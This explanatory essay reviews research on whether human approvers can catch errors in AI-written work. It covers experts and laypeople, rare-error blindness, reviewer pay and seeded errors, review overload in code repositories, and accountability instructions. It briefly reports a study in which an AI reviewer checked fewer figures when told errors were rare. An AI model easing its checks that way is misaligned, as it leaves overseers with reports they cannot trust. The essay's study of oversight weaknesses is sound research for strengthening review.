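None of the 11 people who submitted a circular model noticed the circularity. The two participants who understood the problem were both data scientists, so expertise seems to have made that understanding possible. But most of the experts who built a model still submitted a circular one.

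Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. The low scorers had left most of the work to the agent. One of them gave the job to three subagents, chose not to look at their intermediate reasoning, and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Across all participants, the more of the work people did themselves, the better they understood it (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match).

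However, participants who scored in the upper half of the understanding scale completed an average of 30% of the required work, compared with 76% for the others. One designer sent the agent two prompts, submitted a complete notebook and scored zero for understanding. A data scientist understood everything but finished only an eighth of the task. A manager who saw only the two notebooks would probably have preferred the designer's.

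Reading more did not necessarily help. A designer who said they could not "really pick out issues" but would "keep reading" submitted work that scored 38% for validity, as did another participant who tried to read the output line by line. Two others asked the AI to check itself. One had agents criticise each other's work, and the other asked whether the notebook met all the requirements. Both notebooks were complete, but neither check revealed the circularity.

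A second part of the study was closer to pure review. Instead of producing work with an AI, participants edited a plan and criticised a finished analysis without AI. The researchers had planted eight flaws in the analysis. Fourteen of the 20 participants noticed that an analysis of who uses a piece of software excluded everyone who did not use it. Only three noticed that a chart's scale made tiny differences look large.

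Nobody caught the remaining two flaws that required checking a claim against the evidence. In one, the text described a data-cleaning step that the code did not perform. In the other, the analysis found practically no relationship (correlations of about −0.005), but the write-up discussed what a high or a negative correlation would mean and never reported the actual result. These flaws resemble the conflicting durations in the ibuprofen report, but finding them takes some ability to read code and statistics, which the eight experts presumably had.

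Ma and colleagues describe their findings as "hypothesis-generating" rather than confirmed effects. Their 20 participants all came from one company, rated their own expertise and used one agent on one task. The experts' scores varied so widely that, by a rough calculation, the true gap in understanding could be anywhere from 9 points in the novices' favour to 67 in the experts'. Job applicants get several days for the same assessment, which would leave more time to check. The agent also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and stronger models may be less prone to this mistake. The comparison between experts and novices is therefore tentative, but even a small sample is enough to show that qualified people can submit an invalid analysis without noticing.

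### Physicians outside their specialty

Larger experiments have compared physicians who differ in how well they know the task. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each case came with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two of the eight. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI. That label did not significantly affect accuracy.

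Twenty-eight percent of the radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice, and 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected both pieces and 42% gave a wrong diagnosis both times. If everyone who rejected the wrong advice also found the right diagnosis, radiologists were right in about 50% of the cases with wrong advice and the other physicians in about 38%.

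The radiologists were better with correct advice too. Their accuracy was 40 points higher with correct advice than with wrong advice, compared with 38 points for the other physicians. That puts the radiologists ahead by about 15 points when the advice was right and by about 13 when it was wrong. Knowledge of the task raised accuracy by a similar amount in both situations, as clinical experience did in the Swedish eardrum study. It did not make radiologists especially resistant to bad advice. (Nobody read the X-rays without advice, so the experiment can't show how much harm the wrong advice did.)

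The radiologists were better at recognising poor advice, though. They marked wrong advice down by about a full point on the rating scale, while the other physicians marked it down by only 0.4. Wrong advice was much harder to reject in two cases where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Readers often miss abnormalities in these places, and part of a radiologist's competence is knowing to check them.

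Reviewers who know less about a field may gain more from help that points to the evidence. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 222 physicians correct advice, sometimes with the relevant area marked on the image. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 points among non-radiologists and 3.4 points among radiologists. Only the first gain was statistically significant, but the two are close enough that the benefit may have been similar for both groups. Because all the advice was correct, the experiment can't show whether marks help physicians reject a wrong diagnosis. Marking a harmless shadow, for example, could make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

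The most skilled reviewers may lose the most accuracy from computer assistance. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* describes a reanalysis of a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without older computer-aided detection software. With the software, the 44 weaker readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the six best readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the difficult ones. The second result is based on only six people and 15 cancers, but it is plausible that misleading output can make skilled readers miss difficult cancers they would have found alone.

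### What knowledge of AI adds

An organisation might use AI literacy training as a cheaper substitute for domain competence, since one course could serve all its staff. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how knowledge of AI relates to reliance on it in a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They could then change their answer after receiving advice, which could be right or wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst.

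Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. Among people with the lowest scores, the estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20%. It rose to 25% for people with somewhat higher scores, then fell to 16% at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

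But the curve shows how much people relied on the AI, not how well they judged its advice, because a person who rarely changes their answer rejects good advice along with bad. Most participants had little basis for judging the advice, since they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. The top of the curve is also uncertain, because only 25 people in the survey answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

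A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measured responses to correct and incorrect AI advice separately. It compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point, who did the same task, with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the comparison group. Cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as the comparison group did (44.4% and 45.1%).

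The cadets knew more about AI, and the researchers suggest that West Point's training may explain the result. However, after they adjusted for several differences between participants, a person's AI background did not predict how often they followed wrong advice. The cadets had also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52% for the public, but practice scores did not predict errors once the analysis accounted for whether someone was a cadet. So the cadets had an advantage as a group, but the experiment can't show which part of their education, selection or motivation produced it. They also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar.

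Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5%) as when told that it was still in training (4.6%), while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. This difference between the groups looks like useful AI literacy. A lay reviewer needs no domain knowledge to consider how well a tool has performed on similar work. But that evidence concerns the tool's average reliability, and the reviewer still has to decide about the particular output.

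### Twenty minutes with a search engine

Laypeople may be able to make up for their lack of knowledge by doing research. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this idea under favorable conditions in *Confirmation bias*. They paid 106 British freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions each on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers gave a first estimate, saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

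After their research, one group of freelancers got 74% right. The other group, which also received a list of research questions written by the AI, got 73%. Both groups would have done slightly better by accepting every AI answer without research. They showed some discernment, moving further towards the AI's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. But on average, their research made them more confident in the AI even when it was wrong.

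The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. An AI's wrong answer usually contains many correct statements. A freelancer who confirmed that a legal rule existed, for instance, might have trusted the answer more, even though the AI had applied the rule wrongly. In the ibuprofen report, the manager could look up ten true facts about joint pain and feel reassured about a conclusion that none of them supports.

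A further ten people answered the same questions by searching the web without seeing the AI's answers. They also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had the AI's help, and another two scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but their results suggest that laypeople can work out a good deal about specialist questions. What the freelancers mostly failed to do was use that ability to correct the AI. (The questions the AI got wrong may also have been harder to research.)

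Questioning the AI directly sometimes worked. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people each discussed four questions with a chatbot, which had originally answered one of the four wrong. Of the 192 people, 72 answered that question correctly. In 40 of those 72 conversations, people had drawn out contradictions in the chatbot's claims, combined information from it, or both. In another 20, the chatbot supported the right answer this time.

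Overall, these participants got 71% right, compared with 75% for the chatbot alone. Based on these figures, they corrected about 38% of the chatbot's wrong answers and spoiled about 18% of its right ones. At those rates, their review would have helped only if the chatbot had been wrong about a third of the time or more. Recchia and colleagues add that looking for contradictions won't expose a model whose mistakes are consistent, or one that hides its errors well. The chatbot was a version of GPT-3.5, and today's models are much less likely to reveal their mistakes.

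### Tutors who overruled good advice

One experiment suggests that approvers need not always be professionals. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 non-tutors to judge how tutors had praised pupils. All participants first read guidelines that defined good praise as specific, sincere recognition of a pupil's effort. They then judged 20 responses without AI and 80 with suggestions from GPT-4, which the researchers arranged to be right 80% of the time.

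The table shows how often participants were wrong, averaged over the different ways of displaying the AI's suggestion.

| Situation | Tutors wrong | Non-tutors wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, suggestion hidden | 25% | 22% |
| AI right, suggestion shown | 18% | 11% |
| AI wrong, suggestion hidden | 52% | 54% |
| AI wrong, suggestion shown | 70% | 80% |

The tutors resisted wrong suggestions better but also overruled more correct ones. Since the AI was usually right, the non-tutors were more accurate with its help, getting 75% of their judgments correct against 72% for the tutors. At these rates, the tutors would do better only if the AI were wrong more than about 42% of the time.

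This is a real drawback of professional confidence, and an organisation that assigns experts to review a reliable AI may face it. But without the AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the non-tutors (70% and 71%, a difference that could easily be chance). The tutors were 22 years old on average, and everyone had just studied the same guidelines. The experiment therefore compared people with and without a professional background, but found no sign that the background made them more competent at this task. The tutors seem to have trusted themselves more than their accuracy justified.

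The non-tutors were not a good check on the AI either. They gained by following it, which is what a person with no means of judging should do if the AI is usually right, but they still scored five points below the AI alone. Someone who accepts everything matches the AI's accuracy and never exceeds it. In decision support, this can be a great improvement on working alone, but it provides no safeguard against the AI's errors.

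### Is a lay approver no check at all?

These findings help to test a simple argument against lay approval. The argument is valid, but each of its three premises is true only in some cases: approving an output requires judging whether it is correct, a layperson cannot judge that, and nothing else in the process enables them to. When all three are true, the layperson's decision is unrelated to whether the output is correct, so it can't filter out errors.

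Reviewers who vouch for the whole content when they sign have to judge all of it. The manager who signs the ibuprofen report appears to be vouching for all of it, but some approvals cover less. A client who approves an AI-drafted will may be confirming only that it leaves the house to the right person, which the client can judge better than anyone, while a lawyer answers for the will's validity.

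A reviewer who vouches for a whole report but can judge only part of it may still reduce errors, but this benefit shrinks fastest when the model stops making mistakes that a layperson can see. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 reports and gets 50 wrong, 30 through clerical slips and 20 through errors of substance. A lay reviewer fixes 24 of the slips and none of the errors of substance, and spoils 5 good reports, leaving 31 faulty ones. If next year's model makes no clerical slips but the same 20 errors of substance, the reviewer will have nothing they can fix and will still spoil about 5 reports, raising the total from 20 to 25.

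Whether a layperson can tell right from wrong also depends on the error. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) treats checking a chain of reasoning as a different mental task from solving the problem, and checking can be much easier. Someone who can't find the prime factors of 8,633 can still confirm the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. The manager has no such test for a missing contraindication, because they would have to suspect that one exists before looking for it. Research can help, as the ten people without AI showed, but most of the freelancers who saw the AI's answer first did no better than the AI.

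It would be wrong, too, to infer that anyone with domain competence can do what the layperson can't. Most of the experts who built a model in Ma and colleagues' study submitted a circular one. Domain competence gives a reviewer the ability to find such an error, and the reviewer still has to examine the part of the work that contains it. (Some laws require the people who oversee AI to be competent, which by itself secures only the ability.)

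Whether an approver who lacks knowledge of the field has another way to check the content depends more on the organisation than on the approver. A pharmacist may already have checked a report's medical content, leaving the manager to check the figures and confirm that the pharmacist signed. Software can also direct scarce experts to likely mistakes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one component searches for errors and another filters out false alarms. The system found errors in published research papers that the papers' authors then confirmed. A tool like this could alert a lay approver to passages that need an expert's attention, but an expert would still have to judge whether they are wrong.

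Help from the same AI that wrote the output is a weaker substitute for expertise. GPT-4 wrote research questions for the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study, but these brought no overall benefit. Specialists judged only about half of the highest-priority questions likely to lead a layperson in a useful direction. In Ma and colleagues' study, agents that criticised each other's work missed the circularity.

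A lay approver can also refuse to sign what they cannot judge and pass it to someone who can. AI literacy and familiarity with the procedure may be most useful for prompting this referral, but it depends on whether approvers recognise the limits of their knowledge. Confidence is a poor guide to those limits. In Ma and colleagues' study, participants who had been more comfortable delegating to AI were considerably more confident in their results, but their work scored no higher. The people who answered film questions with a chatbot's help hardly ever said that they didn't know. An organisation can avoid relying on approvers' self-knowledge by deciding in advance which outputs must go to an expert. For example, it could require the manager to send every report that recommends a drug to a pharmacist, however sound the report looks.

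## Rare errors, heavy workloads and the incentive to check

Suppose a pharmacist reviews every AI-written report that recommends a drug. The pharmacist knows enough to spot a missing contraindication, but may approve the next report without checking for omissions if the last 200 were sound and another 30 are waiting. Rare errors are harder to notice, reviewers gain less by searching for them, and a long queue leaves little time to search.

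### Rare targets

Unlike Bainbridge's operators, a reviewer whose mind wanders can look at the draft again. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* similarly distinguishes classic vigilance experiments, in which signals come and go, from medical screening.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in displays of overlapping photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

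Professionals show the same pattern at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the women had cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers.

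The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers, but the radiologists believed that the clinic cases were real patients, which should have made them more careful there, if anything. The images also carried marks from older computer-aided detection software, so such marks do not remove the effect.

The false alarm rate, by contrast, was higher in the laboratory (27%) than in the clinic (20%), although this difference could be chance. Suppose 10 women in 1,000 have cancer. At the clinic rates, radiologists would miss 3 cancers and raise 198 false alarms. At the laboratory rates, they would miss 1.2 cancers and raise 267 false alarms, so they would find 1.8 more cancers but raise 69 more false alarms. People who rarely see a target become less willing to report one, which is often sensible but reduces the share of targets they catch.

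Haste explains some misses. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people speed up when targets are rare, and that they can correct many of the resulting misses if given the chance. But haste is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) had 152 participants, who weren't radiologists, each look for cancer in 300 mammograms. Thirty of the mammograms showed cancer, and a computer aid failed to flag ten of those. Participants had to confirm every answer, but misses still rose when the aid failed.

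The rare target in both mammography studies was a cancer, whereas someone reviewing a good AI's output is looking for the AI's rare mistakes. Neither study varied how often the software was wrong. The effect probably carries over to checking a letter or a contract, but visual search experiments cannot establish that.

Adding reviewers may not solve the problem of missed rare errors. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), both individual labellers and groups with pooled answers were more likely to miss positive cases when those cases were rarer. Pooling more answers usually reduced misses, but not in a condition where individuals missed more than half of the rare cases, because most of the group then made the same mistake.

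### What a reviewer gains by checking

Reviewers can also choose not to check. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, said they checked more or less depending on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some realised only afterwards that their attention had slipped.

Suppose an organisation pays a reviewer £R for each output that turns out to be correct. The AI is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, and catches errors at the rate q(e) = e. Effort has a cost of e²/2, so checking as hard as possible is as unpleasant as losing £0.50. The output ends up correct with probability 1 − p(1 − e), so the reviewer's expected gain is

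R × [1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2

A little more effort raises expected pay at the rate Rp and the cost of effort at the rate e. The reviewer stops where the two are equal:

e = Rp

To hold effort at 0.5, so that the reviewer catches half of the errors, the organisation must set R at 0.5/p.

| AI error rate | Pay per correct output | Average pay per output | Average pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
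| 10% | £5 | £4.75 | £95 |
| 1% | £50 | £49.75 | £9,950 |
| 0.1% | £500 | £499.75 | £999,500 |

The effort costs the reviewer only £0.125 per output in every row. The pay has to be so high because nearly all of it is for outputs the AI got right, so a reviewer who approves everything unread still collects almost the full amount.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School identified this problem in 2025 and named it the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the paradox can lead a rational manager to delay adopting a better AI, to let the AI work unchecked and accept occasional failures, or to prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert.

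Bastani and Cachon recommend an AI that makes errors in predictable places. Suppose the AI errs 1% of the time overall, but all its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of the outputs, where it errs 10% of the time. The organisation can pay £5 per correct output for that tenth and nothing for the rest. This cuts the average cost per output from £49.75 to less than £0.48, with the same share of errors caught.

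*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026), the source of the illustrative formulas for effort and cost above, proves a more general result. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, the expected pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. Checking only a random sample of outputs does not help, because the AI is usually right on those too.

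They also prove that, as errors become rarer, pay must grow without limit under any scheme based only on accuracy, including bonuses for reaching a target and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. Their lower bound on pay for these schemes grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the error rate, which is much slower than growth with 1/p itself. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, log(1/p) only triples, while 1/p grows a hundredfold.

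This second proof keeps the payment rule, and therefore the batch size, fixed while the AI improves. In theory, larger batches could preserve the incentive to check. With an error rate of 0.1%, a single prize of about £824 for an error-free batch of 1,000 outputs would also hold effort at 0.5, at an average cost of £0.50 per output. But the organisation would need to know the right answer to all 1,000 outputs before it could award the prize, and it would then have little need for the reviewer.

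Neither result depends on the reviewer being biased or lazy. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about workers who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over unchecked. In their model, a worker does best by handing over either everything or nothing, so a tiny difference in checking ability can lead two workers to work in completely different ways. Some workers rationally hand over too much and check too little from their employer's point of view, because they put in the effort of checking while the employer bears much of the losses from mistakes.

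### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to plant seeded errors in the queue and pay a bonus for correcting them. Let ρ be the share of items that contain a seeded error and b the bonus. The reviewer knows both numbers but not which items are seeded. The expected gain from effort is now ρbe − e²/2, which is greatest when

e = ρb

If the organisation seeds 5% of items with errors and pays a £10 bonus for each one corrected, the reviewer's effort no longer depends on the AI's error rate. It stays at 0.5 whether the AI errs 10% of the time or almost never. The reviewer corrects half of the seeded errors, so bonuses average £0.25 per item reviewed, plus the cost of preparing the seeds and any basic wage.

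Bonuses can sustain a reviewer's effort and still not be worth paying. In a queue of 1,000 items, 50 are seeded and the bonuses come to £250. If the AI errs 1% of the time, the reviewer also catches about 4.75 real errors, at £53 each. If it errs 0.1% of the time, the reviewer catches about half a real error, at £526 per error. This is far below the £999,500 in the table, but it may still be more than the error would have cost.

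Seeds may also improve attention without a bonus, by making errors more common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched displays of letters for targets, sometimes with extra displays mixed in that the researchers knew contained a target. In the experiment that tracked eye movements, students found 75.6% of the targets in the ordinary displays when the extra ones were included and 68.0% when they were not. Airport software similarly inserts images of guns or explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags, alerts screeners immediately when they have found one, and identifies screeners who need more training.

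When all the extra displays contained one letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Similarly, a reviewer who repeatedly sees seeded dosing errors may get better at checking doses but not at noticing a missing warning. Seeded errors therefore need to include omissions and faulty reasoning, although these are harder to create than a wrong number.

Evidence from medical screening is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeding with known cases did not raise the share of cancers detected above the share found by double screening. Double screening is a demanding comparison because it already includes a second look, but the result means that seeding isn't an obvious replacement for a second reader.

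Seeded errors give reviewers less incentive to check ordinary items if the seeds are recognisable. Effort on an ordinary item falls to 0.4 if the reviewer thinks it has only a 4% chance of being seeded, and to zero if the reviewer can always tell. Yin and colleagues suggest using the AI's own past mistakes as seeds, because they look exactly like other real errors. None of the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study reported recognising an inserted mammogram.

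Seeded errors could also reach patients or customers. At an effort of 0.5, the reviewer approves 25 of the 50 seeded items. With an AI error rate of 0.1%, the same reviewer catches, on average, about half a real error in the whole queue. If more than about 2% of the missed seeds reached a patient or customer, they would do more damage than the checking prevented. Evans and colleagues gave their inserted cases fictitious names and blocked them from official reports. An organisation that seeds errors into letters or code would need a similar safeguard to stop seeded items after a reviewer approves them.

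Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on simulated reviewers, who responded to the bonus as the formulas assume or somewhat more weakly. The simulations show what would happen if human reviewers responded in the same way, but not whether they would.

### What the payment model leaves out

Most reviewers draw a salary rather than a fee for each correct output, and many care about patients, clients or their own standards. This motivation can also fade as errors become rare. If catching an error gives a reviewer as much satisfaction as receiving £50, that satisfaction alone produces an effort of 0.5 when the AI errs 1% of the time, but only 0.05 when it errs 0.1% of the time. Pride in checking properly, even when there is nothing to find, does not depend on the error rate. The Wharton summary warns that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when an AI rarely fails, but it gives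 no measurements.

The model also rules out negative pay. Without that limit, an organisation could pay a flat fee and fine the reviewer £R for each wrong output, which creates the same incentive as paying £R for each correct one. With effort at 0.5, the fines would average £0.25 per output whatever the AI's error rate, because rarer errors would mean larger but less frequent fines. Few people would accept a £500 fine for missing a single error, but the threat of losing a job or a licence can have a similar effect.

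Another assumption is that reviewers never spoil a correct output, but a bonus for finding errors may encourage them to see errors where there are none. By the break-even formula for review, a reviewer who catches half the errors of an AI that is wrong 0.1% of the time does more harm than good if they spoil more than about one in 2,000 correct outputs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare targets but also increased false alarms. False alarms did not increase in Becker and colleagues' experiments, where they were already very rare.

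Money may not fully overcome the effect of rarity. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same. But when rarity and reward conflicted, rarity had the stronger effect. Even with money and feedback, Shaw and Nave's participants accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

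### Minutes per item

Even a fully motivated reviewer may not have time to check everything. Someone who spends seven hours a day reviewing a queue of 200 letters has 2.1 minutes for each. If a letter contains 20 claims and each takes 20 seconds to check, a full check takes 6 minutes 40 seconds. The reviewer can fully check only 63 letters a day, less than a third of the queue, and checking all 200 would take more than three people. If the AI makes it easy to produce 400 letters a day, a single reviewer has 63 seconds for each.

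In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at a software company. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are merged into the main program. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in April 2026, by which time about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored.

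Total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The changes had also become longer, with the median rising from 35 lines to 61. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
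| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

People did much more reviewing than before, which the percentages don't show. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. The number that a person reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65. But the number that nobody reviewed also rose, from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

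A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it and found nothing to say. Still, the rise in silent approvals is consistent with reviewers having less time for each change as volume outgrows their number. The company's target may have added to the pressure because it counted merged pull requests, so time spent reviewing a colleague's code didn't raise an engineer's own total. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends removing output targets that discourage scrutiny.

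The company's records did not show the expected harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-authored changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps human review had been catching few serious errors, or the AI reviewers caught them instead. The damage may also not have surfaced yet, because these measures miss security holes and hard-to-maintain code. He and colleagues see evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that does not establish that less human review is safe. They also studied only one company, which did not cut human review at random.

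An AI reviewer may also check less when it expects few errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reviewer running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial briefs in which the researchers had planted errors. When they truthfully told it how often the drafts were wrong, it looked up more figures at higher error rates. When it could look up only one figure, it caught about a third of the planted errors.

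*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular public code projects. It found no recorded review for 61% of them and a recorded review by a person for only about 16%, although maintainers can read code without leaving a record. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code written by people. The extra rounds could reflect closer attention or code that needed more fixing.

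A small number of very productive contributors may account for much of the unreviewed code. In public projects for AI research and development, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with it. The gap vanished when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. But people reviewed less than 30% of pull requests from contributors who ran fleets of agents. A project can therefore have a normal review rate for most of its contributors while much of its new code comes from a few who produce more than others have time to review.

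## Whether being answerable makes an approver check

When someone approves a pull request without comment, the system still records who approved it. If the code later fails, the company can ask that person why they let it through. The case for naming an approver is that expecting to justify a decision may make people examine the evidence more carefully, and that anyone the decision harms knows whom to ask.

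Naming an approver can make someone answerable for content without ensuring that they checked it. For example, a patient can complain to the doctor who signed a harmful letter even if the doctor never read it. Experiments can test whether having to sign makes doctors read more carefully.

Researchers on this subject distinguish responsibility, the duty to do something, from accountability, having to explain and justify how one did it. A nurse is responsible for checking doses, and is also accountable if a ward manager will ask how the nurse checked them.

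### What people expect to answer for

In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick again used a simulated flight task in which an automated aid sometimes failed. They told some students beforehand that they would have to justify a particular aspect of their performance. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors, but those who expected to answer for their speed or target tracking did not benefit in the same way.

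People seem to take care over whatever they will have to explain. If an organisation names its approvers but asks them only about turnaround times, they will probably focus on approving quickly.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit. In it, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable.

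Professionals responded less to such instructions. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights, and making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. The experimenter's instruction may have added little because pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator every working day. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the same link among students. But careful people may both feel more accountable and check more, so the link does not show that one causes the other.

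### Recent tests with AI advice

*Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment, closely resembled what many organisations do when they name an approver. Ninety-three people, mostly psychology students, played recruiters. In each of two tasks, they chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard whose assessments were wrong for three of the ten. The researchers told one group that data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessments, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

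This group felt more responsible than a control group, but did not check significantly more. They chose 4.16 and 4.19 suitable applicants out of five in the two tasks, compared with 4.10 and 4.46 in the control group. Neither difference was significant. The control group's high scores left little room for improvement. The researchers also suggest that students in any experiment expect someone to evaluate them, which would make the control group feel accountable too.

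Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested 96 licensed physicians in China. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after each diagnosis, and could revise the diagnosis if the AI disagreed. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to four groups. Three groups received a statement dividing responsibility between the physician and the AI's developers, with a matching reminder before the final answer. In the "dynamic" group, reminders about responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

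| Responsibility | Correct diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 15 points |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 19 points |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 38 points |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 4 points |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference, perhaps because they already assumed they were. But with only 24 physicians in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 10. Telling them that responsibility was shared equally may have lowered accuracy, though that difference was not quite significant, and it clearly left their confidence further from their accuracy. The dynamic group did much better, but this may have been because a prompt told them to think again at the right time, regardless of what it said about responsibility. Nobody in the experiment faced consequences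 for a wrong diagnosis.

Le and Kunz's *When humans stop thinking* reports the largest set of recent tests, six experiments with 1,370 people. In one, participants checked four AI-written social media posts for a clothes shop against a short list of facts. Two posts were wrong. One said the shop never closed, and the other promised free shipping on every order. Some participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others read that a basic check would do and that no manager would look at the posts.

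Le and Kunz conclude that a lack of accountability drives complacency. People who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and those who reported more were more likely to accept the wrong posts. But the analysis used how accountable people said they felt rather than the instructions the researchers had randomly assigned, so it has the same weakness as the finding about pilots. Once the analysis allowed for complacency, feeling accountable had no significant direct link with accepting a wrong post. The experiments support a connection between feeling answerable and paying attention, but they are weaker evidence that a manager's instruction reduces errors.

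The link between low accountability and complacency was strongest when participants imagined handling a complex task under a heavy load. Accountability may therefore matter most for approvers with long queues, although they also have the least time to check what they approve.

### Who is asking, and when

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's (1999) review of the psychology of accountability found that accountability generally helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know what their audience thinks. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that people at work usually do know their audience, and that researchers do not know how long the effects of accountability last. Most experiments are short, whereas signing for letters has to keep an approver checking them even after the thousandth.

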